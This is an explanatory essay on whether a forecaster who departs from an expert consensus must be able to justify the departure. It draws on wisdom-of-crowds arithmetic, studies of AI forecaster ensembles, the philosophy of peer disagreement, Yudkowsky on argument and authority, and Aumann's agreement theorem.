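# Expert opinion and explained reasoning: must a forecaster who departs from consensus be able to say why?

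## The question, the terms, and why averages of opinion are hard to beat

Governments, companies and researchers often need a probability for an event whose chances nobody can calculate. A common way to get one is to ask several knowledgeable people and combine their answers, usually by taking the median or mean. The result is called an expert aggregate. Many people feel that a forecaster who disagrees with the aggregate should be able to say why, a rule called the justification norm. It is unclear what the reasons are for, whether having them makes a forecast better, and whether a forecaster without them should adopt the group's number.

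Suppose a panel of experts gives a 3% chance that some event will happen within ten years, and a forecaster who has read much the same material says 30%. The panel's odds are about 1 to 32 and the forecaster's are 3 to 7, about fourteen times higher. Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so someone who started from the panel's estimate would need evidence about fourteen times more likely if the event is going to happen than if it isn't to reach 30%. Does the forecaster have such evidence? Must she be able to explain it, and if so, to whom?

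### What a dissenter might owe, and to whom

The strictest version of the norm concerns belief: she should not hold the 30% at all unless she has an articulable reason, meaning one she can put into words for others to examine. She owes this reason only to herself, for the sake of her own accuracy. A ground she cannot state might be real knowledge, but it might also be mood or wishful thinking, and she has no good way to check. One objection is that some knowledge cannot be put into words. A mountain guide who distrusts a snow slope and cannot say why may still be right far more often than chance, but the strict version would require her to disregard that distrust.

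Under a milder version, she may believe what she likes and owes her audience reasons only when she publishes the number. People who hear "30%" without reasons cannot tell whether it rests on something the panel missed, something the panel considered and rejected, or very little. But an unexplained number from an honest forecaster is still data that others can average with the rest.

The demand for an explanation is strongest when she wants other people to act. A precaution that costs a tenth of the damage it would prevent is a waste of money at the panel's 3%, but at her 30% the expected savings are three times the cost. The case for spending therefore rests entirely on her departure from the panel, and the people who would pay have a much better claim to an explanation than a casual reader.

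One can consistently accept one of these demands and reject another. For example, one can trust the guide's hunch about her own route and still want to hear more before closing the valley. The demands also differ in what evidence is relevant to them. An experiment on whether people forecast better when they have to write down their reasons is relevant to the norm for belief, but has little bearing on what a government should require before it spends money.

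### The working vocabulary

The choice between median and mean can matter a lot. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%, their median is 3% and their mean is 10%. A forecaster who says 30% is far from both figures but fairly close to one of the experts.

Her own 30% is ambiguous too. It may be an independent impression, which is what she would believe from the evidence and arguments without considering what others conclude. Or it may be an all-things-considered belief, which also takes their conclusions into account. An independent impression can include the panel's arguments, but not the fact that the panel arrived at 3%. *Independent impression*, on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the concept to a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias who complained that it had no accepted term. If 30% is her impression and she would bet at 5% after thinking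 about who sits on the panel, she and the panel barely disagree about what to do. Many disputes over "overconfident" forecasts may arise because nobody asked which kind of belief the forecaster was reporting.

A forecaster who moves from 30% towards 3% because of who holds the 3% is deferring, and she can defer to different degrees. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues for a very high degree of deference, in which her own conviction counts for no more than that of any one epistemic peer, someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. If twenty peers average 3%, including her 30% raises the mean to 4.3%, and on this view that should be her belief. Others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, think that modesty of this kind discards too much.

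A forecaster has a personal model when she derives her number from her own account of how the matter works, such as a step-by-step story of how one bank's failure would bring down the next. This is one form of the inside view, which is forecasting from the details of the case. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Lewis imagines a mother who plans to bet against Google's shares because she is sure they will crash. Her belief about Google is an inside view, while an outside view would start from the observation that most day traders make little money.

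A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. An example would be a retired programmer who predicted elections, oil prices and epidemics more accurately than thousands of other entrants. In a tournament on the risks of AI, superforecasters and subject experts disagreed, and neither group persuaded the other.

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the event in the opening example happens, the forecaster at 30% scores 0.49 and the panel, at 3%, scores 0.94. If it does not, she scores 0.09 and the panel 0.0009. Over a long run of similar questions, she would beat the panel if such events happened more than 16.5% of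 the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. On a single question that takes ten years to resolve, the most likely result is that the event does not happen and both sides claim they were right to think it improbable. People ask for arguments partly because scores on such questions come too late and are too few to judge a forecaster by.

### The arithmetic of averaging

If she thinks that she has reasoned well, why should she care about the 3%? Part of the answer is plain algebra. Write *y* for the outcome, *p* for each member's forecast and *m* for the mean of the forecasts. Each member's error splits into two parts:

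*p* − *y* = (*p* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term is 2(*m* − *y*) times the average of (*p* − *m*), and the average distance from a mean is zero, so the term drops out. Rearranging what remains gives:

**squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the forecasts**

Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this in 1994 for groups of neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write it out for a single yes-or-no event. Because a variance is never negative, the mean never does worse than its members do on average, and it does better whenever any two of them differ. This holds whether or not the members are competent, independent or honest. The guarantee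 applies to means but not to medians, though medians often perform well.

Take three forecasters who say 40%, 60% and 80%.

| | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster at 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Forecaster at 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Forecaster at 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of the three errors | 0.187 | 0.387 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.027 | 0.027 |
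| Error of the mean forecast (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

If the event happens, the average error is 0.187, the variance is 0.027, and the mean scores the difference, 0.16. The forecaster at 80% scores 0.04 and beats the mean. If the event does not happen, she comes last and the forecaster at 40% beats the mean. Somebody usually does beat it, but it is hard to know beforehand who that will be.

The identity also does not imply that most members do worse than the mean. In the panel of five above, with its mean of 10%, four members beat the mean if the event does not happen, because the fifth member's 40% pulls it up. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an extreme case. Students in Zurich estimated the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Their mean estimate was 838 and their median was 170, while the true figure was 198.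 Over all six of the study's questions, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. Averaging the logarithms of the estimates instead, which reduces the influence of huge guesses, raised the figure to 77.1%. The problem is milder for panels of forecasters, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, but it still exists.

An aggregate is hard to beat in practice because it is consistent. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions, twenty on each of fifty topics. The crowd's answer was the median, or the most popular answer where the question offered categories. On a single question, it ranked at about the 65th percentile of individual answers, so roughly a third of people did better. Over the twenty questions of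 a topic, the crowd rose to about the 85th percentile, because even the best individuals did badly on some questions and the crowd seldom did. The participants were paid online workers and only five of the fifty topics involved predictions, so these percentiles can't be assumed to hold for panels of specialists. The same pattern should still be expected wherever individual luck varies from question to question.

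Averaging a group's estimates is therefore usually better than relying on the member who seems best. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) compared the expected squared error of a weighted average with that of one person drawn from the group, allowing the draw to favour more skilled members. They conclude that a weighted average is almost always preferable, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify the best member for certain. In the experiments behind *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, many participants wrongly believed that the average of two people's estimates is no more accurate than the two are on average. When the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel, so the average must be more accurate than that.

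### What weakens an aggregate

The panel's mean forecast of 3% could still be badly wrong for several reasons, even if it is closer to the truth than the members' forecasts are on average.

The most serious problem with averaging is shared error. Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the truth plus a random error plus a constant bias. Averaging shrinks the random error but not the bias. Lewis, arguing for averages, points out that if guesses scatter around the truth, the average of ten has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. This requires the errors to be independent. If the errors of any two panel members have a correlation of one half, the average of a hundred members is slightly less accurate than the average of two whose errors are independent. A large panel whose members trained in the same departments and read the same papers may therefore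 contain far fewer independent opinions than members.

By the same algebra, when members share a strong bias, their forecasts agree, so the variance is close to zero and the mean is about as wrong as each of them. Aitchison and colleagues built teams of AI forecasters for 113 yes-or-no questions from a public tournament and found that the leading models made very similar predictions. In the best team of five forecasts, dropping either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a constant 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Dropping Grok 4, only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered it by about 1.7 points because its predictions were less like the others'. The sample is small, and the authors are more confident in the ranking than in the exact sizes of the effects.

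A dissenter improves a group's forecast when she is different and also reasonably accurate, which is harder. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues against treating disagreement as good in itself, with an example in which diversity more than triples while the squared error of the average grows more than fortyfold. The three forecasters above provide a smaller example. If the 40% forecast drops to 10% and the event happens, the variance triples from 0.027 to 0.087, but the mean's squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.25 because the average member is now much further off.

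Copying makes people share errors they did not share before. Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer each question five times and paid them only for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the others' answers, as an average or in full, and some saw nothing. Among those who saw the answers, diversity fell sharply, the group's error did not fall significantly, and members became more confident. Simoiu and colleagues found that the crowd did worse when people saw its current answer before giving their own.

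Other results go the opposite way. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work in which feedback, whether as statistics or as arguments, improved accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that letting some people carry more influence than others tends to help when a few wild guesses distort the first average, and tends to hurt when they don't. So discussion does not always make a group less accurate. But if a panel's members adjust to each other before anyone records their views, the panel can no longer tell thirty judgements from one judgement repeated thirty times.

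This bears on the milder version of the norm. If the forecaster at 30% keeps quiet because she cannot justify her number, or reports 3% to be safe, the panel looks more unanimous than it is. In defending epistemic modesty, Lewis considers someone whose credence is 0.8 before she accounts for her peers' views and 0.6 afterwards. He thinks, in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, that the 0.8 is usually more helpful to publish, since others can then do their own averaging, and that the 0.6 is for her private use. Forbidding unexplained numbers would deprive the aggregate of information it depends on, while requiring forecasters to say which of the two numbers they are giving would take almost no effort.

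A panel may also contain the wrong people. *Modeling Expertise in Group Decisions* notes that perceived and actual expertise can differ, and whoever assembles a panel can generally judge only perceived expertise. When members have track records, it helps to use them. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen analysed 1,233 judges' forecasts of almost 200 current events. They got better results by weighting judges by their past contributions to the group's accuracy than by weighting them equally. In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Duke's Fuqua School of Business reports that Soll, Larrick and Mannes give similar advice, recommending averaging only the top judges if past performance allows a ranking. No such ranking exists for events that have never happened or are decades away, so whoever assembles the panel has to rely on titles and reputations.

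Incentives can also distort the judgment of a good panel. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* states the mechanism in its title. An expert who is penalized for being wrong alone, but not for being wrong with others, has a motive to stay close to the others' view whatever she privately thinks. An expert whose funding depends on a danger being large has a motive to say that it is.

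A forecaster who can point to one of these faults has only part of a reason for her 30%. Lewis asks people who debunk the experts how they themselves are better, since a bias that affects professionals may affect amateurs just as much, and the professionals still know more. The question is fair, and the arithmetic supports it, since a panel with a shared bias can still be closer to the truth than most of the people who have noticed the bias. He proposes that a dissenter who believes she has evidence the experts lack should publish it and see how much they change their views. This test is open only to someone who can put her evidence into words, and it assumes that capable people who have all the same evidence will reach similar conclusions.

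## Two philosophers who shared every argument and still disagreed

A dissenter who publishes her evidence and waits for the experts to agree is relying on capable people to draw similar conclusions from the same evidence, but in philosophy they often don't. In a well-known example, David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen kept disagreeing about free will long after each had understood the other's arguments. Lewis (not the Gregory Lewis who defends epistemic modesty) was one of the most influential philosophers of the late twentieth century.

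### An insight that van Inwagen could not pass on

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. Van Inwagen argued that it rules out free will. His main argument is that if determinism is true, whatever a woman does today follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before her birth, and since she has no control over either, she has no control over what she does. Lewis replied that van Inwagen had confused two abilities. Suppose that determinism is true and she keeps her hand on the table. According to Lewis, she could have raised her hand, and if she had, some law of nature would have failed shortly beforehand. But she would not have caused the failure, so her freedom to raise her hand does not require a power to break laws of nature. Van Inwagen later called the essay containing this reply possibly the finest ever written about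 free will, but it did not change his mind.

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), van Inwagen asks how he can still believe he is right when Lewis, a philosopher of "truly formidable intelligence", knows every argument he could offer and rejects the conclusion. His best guess is that he has some philosophical insight that Lewis lacks. It would have to be incommunicable, because he has done all he can to communicate it and Lewis has understood everything he said. He admits that this guess may be wrong and is confident only that the question has some good answer. Otherwise he would have to become what he calls a philosophical skeptic, someone who listens to the debates and never declares a winner.

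The paper's larger subject is the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford's principle that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Van Inwagen complains that people use the principle against religion and exempt everything else. On many political questions, learned and honest people who know the same facts have argued for decades without agreeing. He imagines an archaeologist who thinks an object from a Neolithic tomb served in a fertility rite, while a rival thinks people used it to wind flax. If the evidence really supports the archaeologist, why does the rival, who knows it just as well, still disagree?

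If evidence includes only what anyone can inspect, such as photographs, records and printed arguments, van Inwagen thinks it cannot justify most philosophical and political beliefs, because if it could, people would agree about them far more than they do. If evidence also includes insight that can't be communicated, some of those beliefs may be justified, but a religious believer can claim such insight too, and nobody is in a position to rule it out. Van Inwagen finds the second view less unattractive, but says he has not argued that any of his beliefs is justified.

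Unlike the mountain guide, who can't say why she distrusts a slope, he has stated his reasons at length. But he can't say why they should convince him and not Lewis.

In *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson calls this a clear case of bias and thinks van Inwagen should be much less certain. A commenter replied that the two men's positions are symmetrical, so the post could as well have warned Lewis against disagreeing with van Inwagen. That is fair, but it doesn't help van Inwagen, because Lewis presumably felt that he saw the matter clearly too. If people who are wrong feel this insight about as often as people who are right, the feeling is no evidence of being right. The guide is in a better position because slopes either slide or hold, so she accumulates a record over the years, while nobody has a record of correct answers about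 free will.

Another post on the blog, *Reasonable Disagreement*, tries to defend van Inwagen. It argues that philosophers must have incommunicable beliefs, because the beliefs they can communicate do not adequately explain their disagreements. At most this explains why they disagree, and it gives neither side a reason to think that its own incommunicable belief is the true one. A more promising defence appeals to competence. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl, 2023) discusses cases in which two people seem justified in drawing different inferences from the same evidence because they have different abilities. A chess master and a beginner can look at the same board, and only the master is justified in concluding that White wins. But either van Inwagen or Lewis could be the one with the greater ability.

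### Moving towards the peer

Philosophers have since argued about simpler cases, where it is easier to say what each side should do. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007), five friends split a restaurant bill and two of them work out the shares in their heads, one getting $43 and the other $45. The two have done this many times, have been right equally often when they disagreed, and are both as sober and alert as usual. Christensen takes what is called the conciliatory view of disagreement and thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. Similarly, he thinks that if two meteorologists with the same data and equally good records put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%, each should move towards the other's forecast.

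To test the idea that both meteorologists could be rational and need not resolve their disagreement, Christensen describes two doctors who have examined the same patient. One gives 65% to theory A, which is simpler, and 35% to theory B, which fits the data slightly better. The other doctor's figures are the reverse. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. It would be strange for the first doctor to say that the evidence supports his colleague's view just as well as his own, and then order the treatment because his own view happens to favour A. Christensen concludes that the first doctor must either think his colleague has weighed the evidence badly or move his own figures towards hers.

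*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends the equal weight view, the strictest conciliatory position, which holds that a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. Elga argues that the alternative leads to absurdity. Suppose that whenever she disagrees with a certain peer, she thinks it 70% likely that she is right, just because the view is hers. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right about seventy times. She could then conclude that she is the better judge without checking any answers.

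To prevent this, Elga says she must judge how likely she is to be right using what she believed before she thought the question through. She may not mark her peer down for giving an answer that now looks wrong. Without such a rule, a novice could dismiss any number of experts because they had all, in his view, got this one question wrong. She may still use other information about the circumstances. If the friend in the restaurant announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen allows the first diner to keep believing that it is $43. The diner knows that he isn't joking or drugged, but he can't be as sure about his friend.

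Elga admits that the view seems to have two unwelcome consequences. It appears to require people to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question, since their peers disagree about them. It also leaves people very little room to trust themselves: someone with 99 peers must give her own careful thinking a weight of one hundredth, so she might as well just poll everyone. A forecaster who says 30% when a panel says 3% will recognise this second problem, which Gregory Lewis accepts as a consequence of the view.

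Elga denies that the first consequence follows in practice. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so neither regarded the other as a peer on the subject in the first place. The same reasoning might excuse van Inwagen, who also disagreed with David Lewis about whether unrealised possibilities are physical objects and about how people persist through time. But the excuse is uncomfortable, because it implies that the more two people disagree, the less they have to listen to each other. Van Inwagen doesn't use it, and describes his opponents as at least as well qualified as he is by every objective standard.

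The equal weight view also has trouble with disagreement about itself. Brian Weatherson points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) that some capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who holds it should, by its own rule, become less confident in it. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 AM that he is less confident in the conciliatory view than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, but probably still a bit more confident than the view allows. This is awkward for conciliationists, though a rule can be correct even if its followers ought to doubt it.

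### Following the evidence

The main alternative is the steadfast view, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Thomas Kelly. He holds that what people should believe depends on what their evidence supports. If Jack and Jill disagree about the same evidence and Jack has read it correctly, he may keep his conclusion. Catherine Elgin explains in *Persistent disagreement*, an article in the magazine Seminar, that on this view Jack should take the disagreement itself to show that Jill's reasoning contains a flaw, even if he can't find it.

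The case for this is better than it may sound. Before Jack heard from Jill, he based his belief on the evidence and did not count his own opinion as a further ground. Once Jill gives her opinion, the two opinions roughly cancel. But the evidence they started from still favours Jack's conclusion, and the fact that someone misread it seems no reason to stop counting it.

Kelly's view also avoids an odd result of giving weight only to opinions. Suppose Jack and Jill both misread the evidence in the same way. If only their opinions mattered, each could take the other's agreement as a reason to keep their belief, and two bad inferences would produce a reasonable belief. Weatherson (2009) calls this epistemic laundering in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* He suggests that conciliationists could avoid it by applying their rule only to people who judged rationally. But then Jack can't know whether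 the rule applies to him unless he already knows that he judged rationally.

Elgin objects that Jill can use Kelly's reasoning just as well as Jack. Each will think the other is irrational, and there is no way to tell which of them is right without first settling the question they disagree about. The steadfast view permits whoever read the evidence correctly to hold firm, but both think they did. This may be the right standard for someone who later learns the answer and is judging who reasoned well, but it is less useful to Jack during the argument.

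The two camps are partly answering different questions. Kelly asks what the evidence supports, while Christensen and Elga ask what people should do when they can't tell for themselves whether they have read it correctly. Kelly later gave more weight to peers' opinions, treating them as part of the total evidence along with the original grounds. On this later view, Jack may stay closer to his own answer if he has in fact reasoned well, but he should usually adjust it.

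### Being justified and being able to show it

In work from the 1980s, the philosopher William Alston distinguished between being justified in a belief and being able to show that one is. A small child who hears her mother's voice from the kitchen is justified in believing that her mother is there, even though she couldn't defend the reliability of hearing. Alston thought that philosophers often mistakenly conclude that someone isn't justified because she can't show that she is. If every justified belief needed a further justified belief that it was justified, that belief would need another, and so on, and nobody would ever be justified in believing anything.

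Weatherson uses a similar regress to argue that people can properly use a basic rule of inference without first having reason to think it sound. By contrast, he says, a cook who has no reason to think her kitchen scale works isn't justified in believing the weight it displays. A forecaster's hunch about an election or an epidemic seems more like the scale than like a law of logic. It may or may not be reliable, and she can check by comparing her past hunches with what happened. If she has never done so and can't say what the hunch rests on, Alston's distinction doesn't help her much.

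Conciliationists can accept part of what Alston says. Christensen notes that a doctor may regard his way of weighing evidence as more rational than his colleague's without being able to prove it from premises she would accept. Nobody has such a proof even for the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Van Inwagen goes further in *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, an interview in Philosophy Now, claiming that no substantive position in philosophy has a compelling argument for it, with one possible exception. If he is right, being unable to convince Lewis does not set him apart from other philosophers.

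So van Inwagen may be entitled to his view, if he really has the insight. That is a problem for the strict version of the justification norm, which concerns belief. But the demand for reasons still applies to someone who wants others to act, because those others need to know whether the insight is real, and hearing that it might be doesn't help them.

### What an expert adds to an argument already heard

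Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that a forecaster's credentials matter very little if she can state her reasons in full. His essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, on the site Read the Sequences, begins with a man called Arthur who hears two surprising claims about rocks. One comes from Barry, a famous geologist, and the other from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes. Neither gives reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim 90% likely and Charles's 10% likely, which seems sensible.

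Arthur then hears two surprising claims about physics. David backs his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's argument depends on several leaps of faith. Each says this is the best explanation he could give anyone. Arthur again gives 90% to David's claim and 10% to Ernie's.

The difference between authority and argument appears only when Arthur learns more. When he asks Barry and Charles for their arguments and finds them equally good, with references that check out, Barry loses most of his advantage. When he asks David and Ernie for their credentials and finds those equal too, David keeps nearly all of his. Arthur would still want to hear the argument after learning who the authority is, but the authority can add little once he knows the whole argument.

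Yudkowsky explains the difference with a sprinkler. It runs for 10% of the night, and while it runs the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. If all you know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. Night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night. He thinks that truth, arguments and experts form a similar chain:

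**truth → quality of the argument → expert belief**

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe claims that have good arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that a good argument exists, and the existence of a good argument is evidence that the claim is true. Someone who can inspect the argument directly no longer needs the expert's belief as evidence.

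Suppose, for example, that a claim is as likely to be true as false. Good arguments exist for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and an expert believes 90% of the claims with good arguments and 30% of the others. If Arthur learns only that the expert believes the claim, its probability rises from 50% to 65%. If he learns only that the argument is good, it rises to 80%, and also learning that the expert believes the claim leaves it at 80%. If the argument is bad, the probability is 20% whatever the expert believes.

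The result depends on Arthur seeing the whole argument and judging it correctly, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that this never quite happens. A good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out, and some steps rest on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would therefore trust a statement about probability theory slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, a physicist famous for his work on it, than if it came from himself. He also says he found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, where the algebra was enough to resolve the question.

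How much authority matters depends on how well the listener can judge arguments. Suppose Arthur recognises good arguments 90% of the time but mistakes 60% of bad arguments for good ones. When an argument seems good to him, the claim is only 56% likely to be true. If he then learns that the expert believes it, the figure rises to 69%, assuming the two make mistakes independently. The expert's opinion alone would make the claim 65% likely, so it is better evidence for Arthur than his own reading of the argument.

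Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks many people are in this position on many subjects. A friend had complained to him that too few people have the basic skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument. Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a repost of a 2013 essay, says he agreed at first, then realised that it "would be a terrible idea" for more people to have this skill. As a young man he had read books of pseudohistory and found them completely convincing. The rebuttals convinced him just as completely, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. Other cranks offered equally persuasive theories that contradicted the first ones. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and that he should stick with the mainstream view there even when he couldn't answer the case against it.

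This reason for deferring applies when a listener can't tell good arguments from bad ones in the field, even if the experts aren't especially wise. But people have to judge their own ability to tell, and those who are bad at the subject may be bad at that too. Alexander could test himself because he had found several incompatible theories convincing, and at most one of them could be true. Readers who have heard only one side can't test themselves this way.

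### Whether a judgement can replace its evidence

Weatherson examines a thesis that reverses Yudkowsky's. Suppose a rational woman looks at some evidence and judges that a suspect is guilty. She now has both the evidence and the knowledge that a rational person, herself, has judged the suspect guilty. If she counts both, she seems to count the same thing twice. She could ignore the judgement and keep the evidence, which would apply Yudkowsky's principle to her own opinion. Or she could keep the judgement and give the evidence no further weight, which Weatherson calls "Judgments Screen Evidence".

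Fingerprints matter to a detective because they suggest that the suspect was at the scene. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. Likewise, on the thesis Weatherson examines, evidence adds nothing once we know the judgement it led to.

The idea is odd, but he argues that the equal weight view depends on it. If the arithmetic counts only through the judgement each diner reached, there are two equally reliable judgements, $43 and $45, and no reason to prefer either. If the bill and the arithmetic still count separately, they can break the tie. Weatherson thinks a similar idea lies behind Christensen's example of a hospital doctor who becomes less sure of a diagnosis when a nurse tells him he has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms have not changed, but the doctor has reason to trust his judgement less.

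Weatherson rejects the thesis, partly because of a regress. If a judgement screens off the evidence behind it, then reflecting on that judgement produces a second judgement that screens off the first, and a third that screens off the second, until the person judging has no evidence left. A defender might answer that rational judgements survive reflection, so the later ones all agree with the first. Weatherson replies with the example of a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident. By the formula in the example, when the fan's credence is 80%, the right figure is about 78%. But if he adopts 78%, the same formula lowers it to about 76%, and further corrections keep moving him towards 50%. The formula leaves only 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged, and all three are absurd for a game in which one team is clearly stronger.

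Weatherson also describes a doctor, Helen, who is twelve hours into a shift. She thinks a drug is probably right for her patient, but further tests could rule out conditions in which it would do harm. She knows that doctors this far into a shift are usually too cautious. If nothing counted except her judgement and its likely bias, she should skip the tests and prescribe the drug. Weatherson calls that a horrible breach of good practice, because she still has evidence that the drug might be harmful.

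These objections are strong against the claim that a judgement completely replaces its evidence, but they don't show that a judgement tells a fallible person nothing. Weatherson agrees that the sleepless doctor should recheck his diagnosis, though he attributes this to a doctor's duty of care and not to any loss of evidence. In the calculation about Arthur, his own reading of the argument and the expert's opinion were both imperfect signs of the argument's quality, and he did best when he used both. Evidence fully screens off a judgement only for someone who reads it perfectly. If a forecaster remembers arriving at 30% last year but has forgotten why, that judgement is all the evidence she has, and the same is true for anyone who sees her published number without her reasons.

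### Agreement from numbers alone

In his 1976 paper *Agreeing to Disagree*, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem suggesting that people might not need to exchange reasons at all. The theorem concerns two people who start with the same prior probabilities, receive different information, and update by Bayes' rule. If their resulting probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

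*We Can't Disagree Forever*, a 1982 paper by John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis, gives an example of how probability estimates alone can convey information. Somebody draws a number from 1 to 9, all equally likely, and Ann and Bob want to estimate the probability that it is 3 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or exactly 9. Each knows what kind of information the other gets. The number drawn is 1.

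Ann, who knows that the number is in 1–3, says one third. Bob, who knows that it is in 1–4, says one half. Ann hears this and still says one third. If she had been told 4–6, Bob's answer would have shown her that the number was 4, and she would have changed her answer to certainty. Since she didn't, Bob infers that the number is in 1–3 and moves to one third. They now agree, although they have told each other only probabilities.

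The proof of Aumann's theorem works by averaging over all the possibilities that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that Ann gives an event a probability of one third, then any information she might have received within that set of possibilities would have led her to one third. The event's probability given the whole set is an average of these, so it must also be one third. The same reasoning applies to Bob's probability. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability given that set, so their probabilities must match.

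But agreement does not guarantee that they have used all their information. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Bob sees the other, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 50%, whichever side they see. They agree at once, and repeating their estimates would tell them nothing new. But if either said which side their coin showed, the other would know whether the coins match.

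The theorem also assumes that both people are perfect Bayesians, trust each other to be honest and rational, and know how the other would have responded to different information. It is a poor fit for van Inwagen and Lewis in particular, because if free will is compatible with determinism, that is a necessary truth, and an ideal Bayesian is normally supposed to be certain of necessary truths already. The theorem is about people who lack information, but van Inwagen and Lewis disagreed about what followed from information they already had.

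Most people who want to keep their disagreements reject the common prior and say that reasonable people can start from different places. Hanson argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) that this is harder than it looks, because people also have beliefs about where their priors came from. His argument applies to, for example, two sisters who have identical information about a new restaurant's prospects, where one is more hopeful because of a gene that either could have inherited. Once she learns this, she can keep her higher estimate only if she thinks that inheriting the gene had something to do with the restaurant's chances, which it obviously didn't. In Hanson's model, someone whose prior fits her beliefs about its origin must think that it would have been different only if the chances of the events had been different too. She must also think that other people's priors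 don't track those chances in the same way. Two people who agree closely enough about how they came by their priors must therefore have the same priors.

A steadfast philosopher can reply that he does dispute the origins of their priors. Van Inwagen suggests that his starting point comes from insight and Lewis's does not. The philosopher could also reject Hanson's requirement, since beliefs about where priors come from depend on priors themselves, and people may differ there too. Hanson has shown that someone who relies on a different prior is committed to claiming that whatever produced it was more reliable than whatever produced everyone else's, but he has not shown that differing priors are impossible. A forecaster can sometimes support the claim of greater reliability with a record of past forecasts.

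### What reasons add to two forecasts of 80%

Suppose a merger seems as likely to go through as to fail, and two forecasters each investigate and say 80%. What should someone who trusts both of them believe? An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and both forecasters started from even odds, so each has found evidence that is four times as likely if the merger is going through as if it isn't.

If one forecaster has spoken to the buyer's bank and the other has studied the regulator's past decisions, their evidence may be independent: once we know whether the merger goes through, knowing one piece of evidence doesn't help us predict the other. We then multiply the two factors of four to get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both forecasters read the same newspaper report, we count the factor of four only once and get 80%, and there are also cases in between.

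| What the two forecasts of 80% rest on | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Shared evidence that doubles the odds, and a separate finding each that doubles them again | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Independent evidence | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The average of the two forecasts is 80% in every row, so averaging ignores the difference between the rows. The chance that the merger fails is 20% in the first row and about 6% in the last, so someone insuring against failure would pay more than three times as much in the first case. Yudkowsky makes the general point that two probabilities, each based on a different fact, do not determine the probability given both facts, because the facts may be related.

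The combined forecast also depends on the starting point. If the forecasters had begun at 80% because four in five such mergers succeed, their forecasts of 80% would show that neither had found anything, and the combined forecast would be 80% however independently they had worked. If they had begun at 20%, each would have needed evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 16 to reach 80%, and two independent findings of that strength would raise the combined forecast to about 98%.

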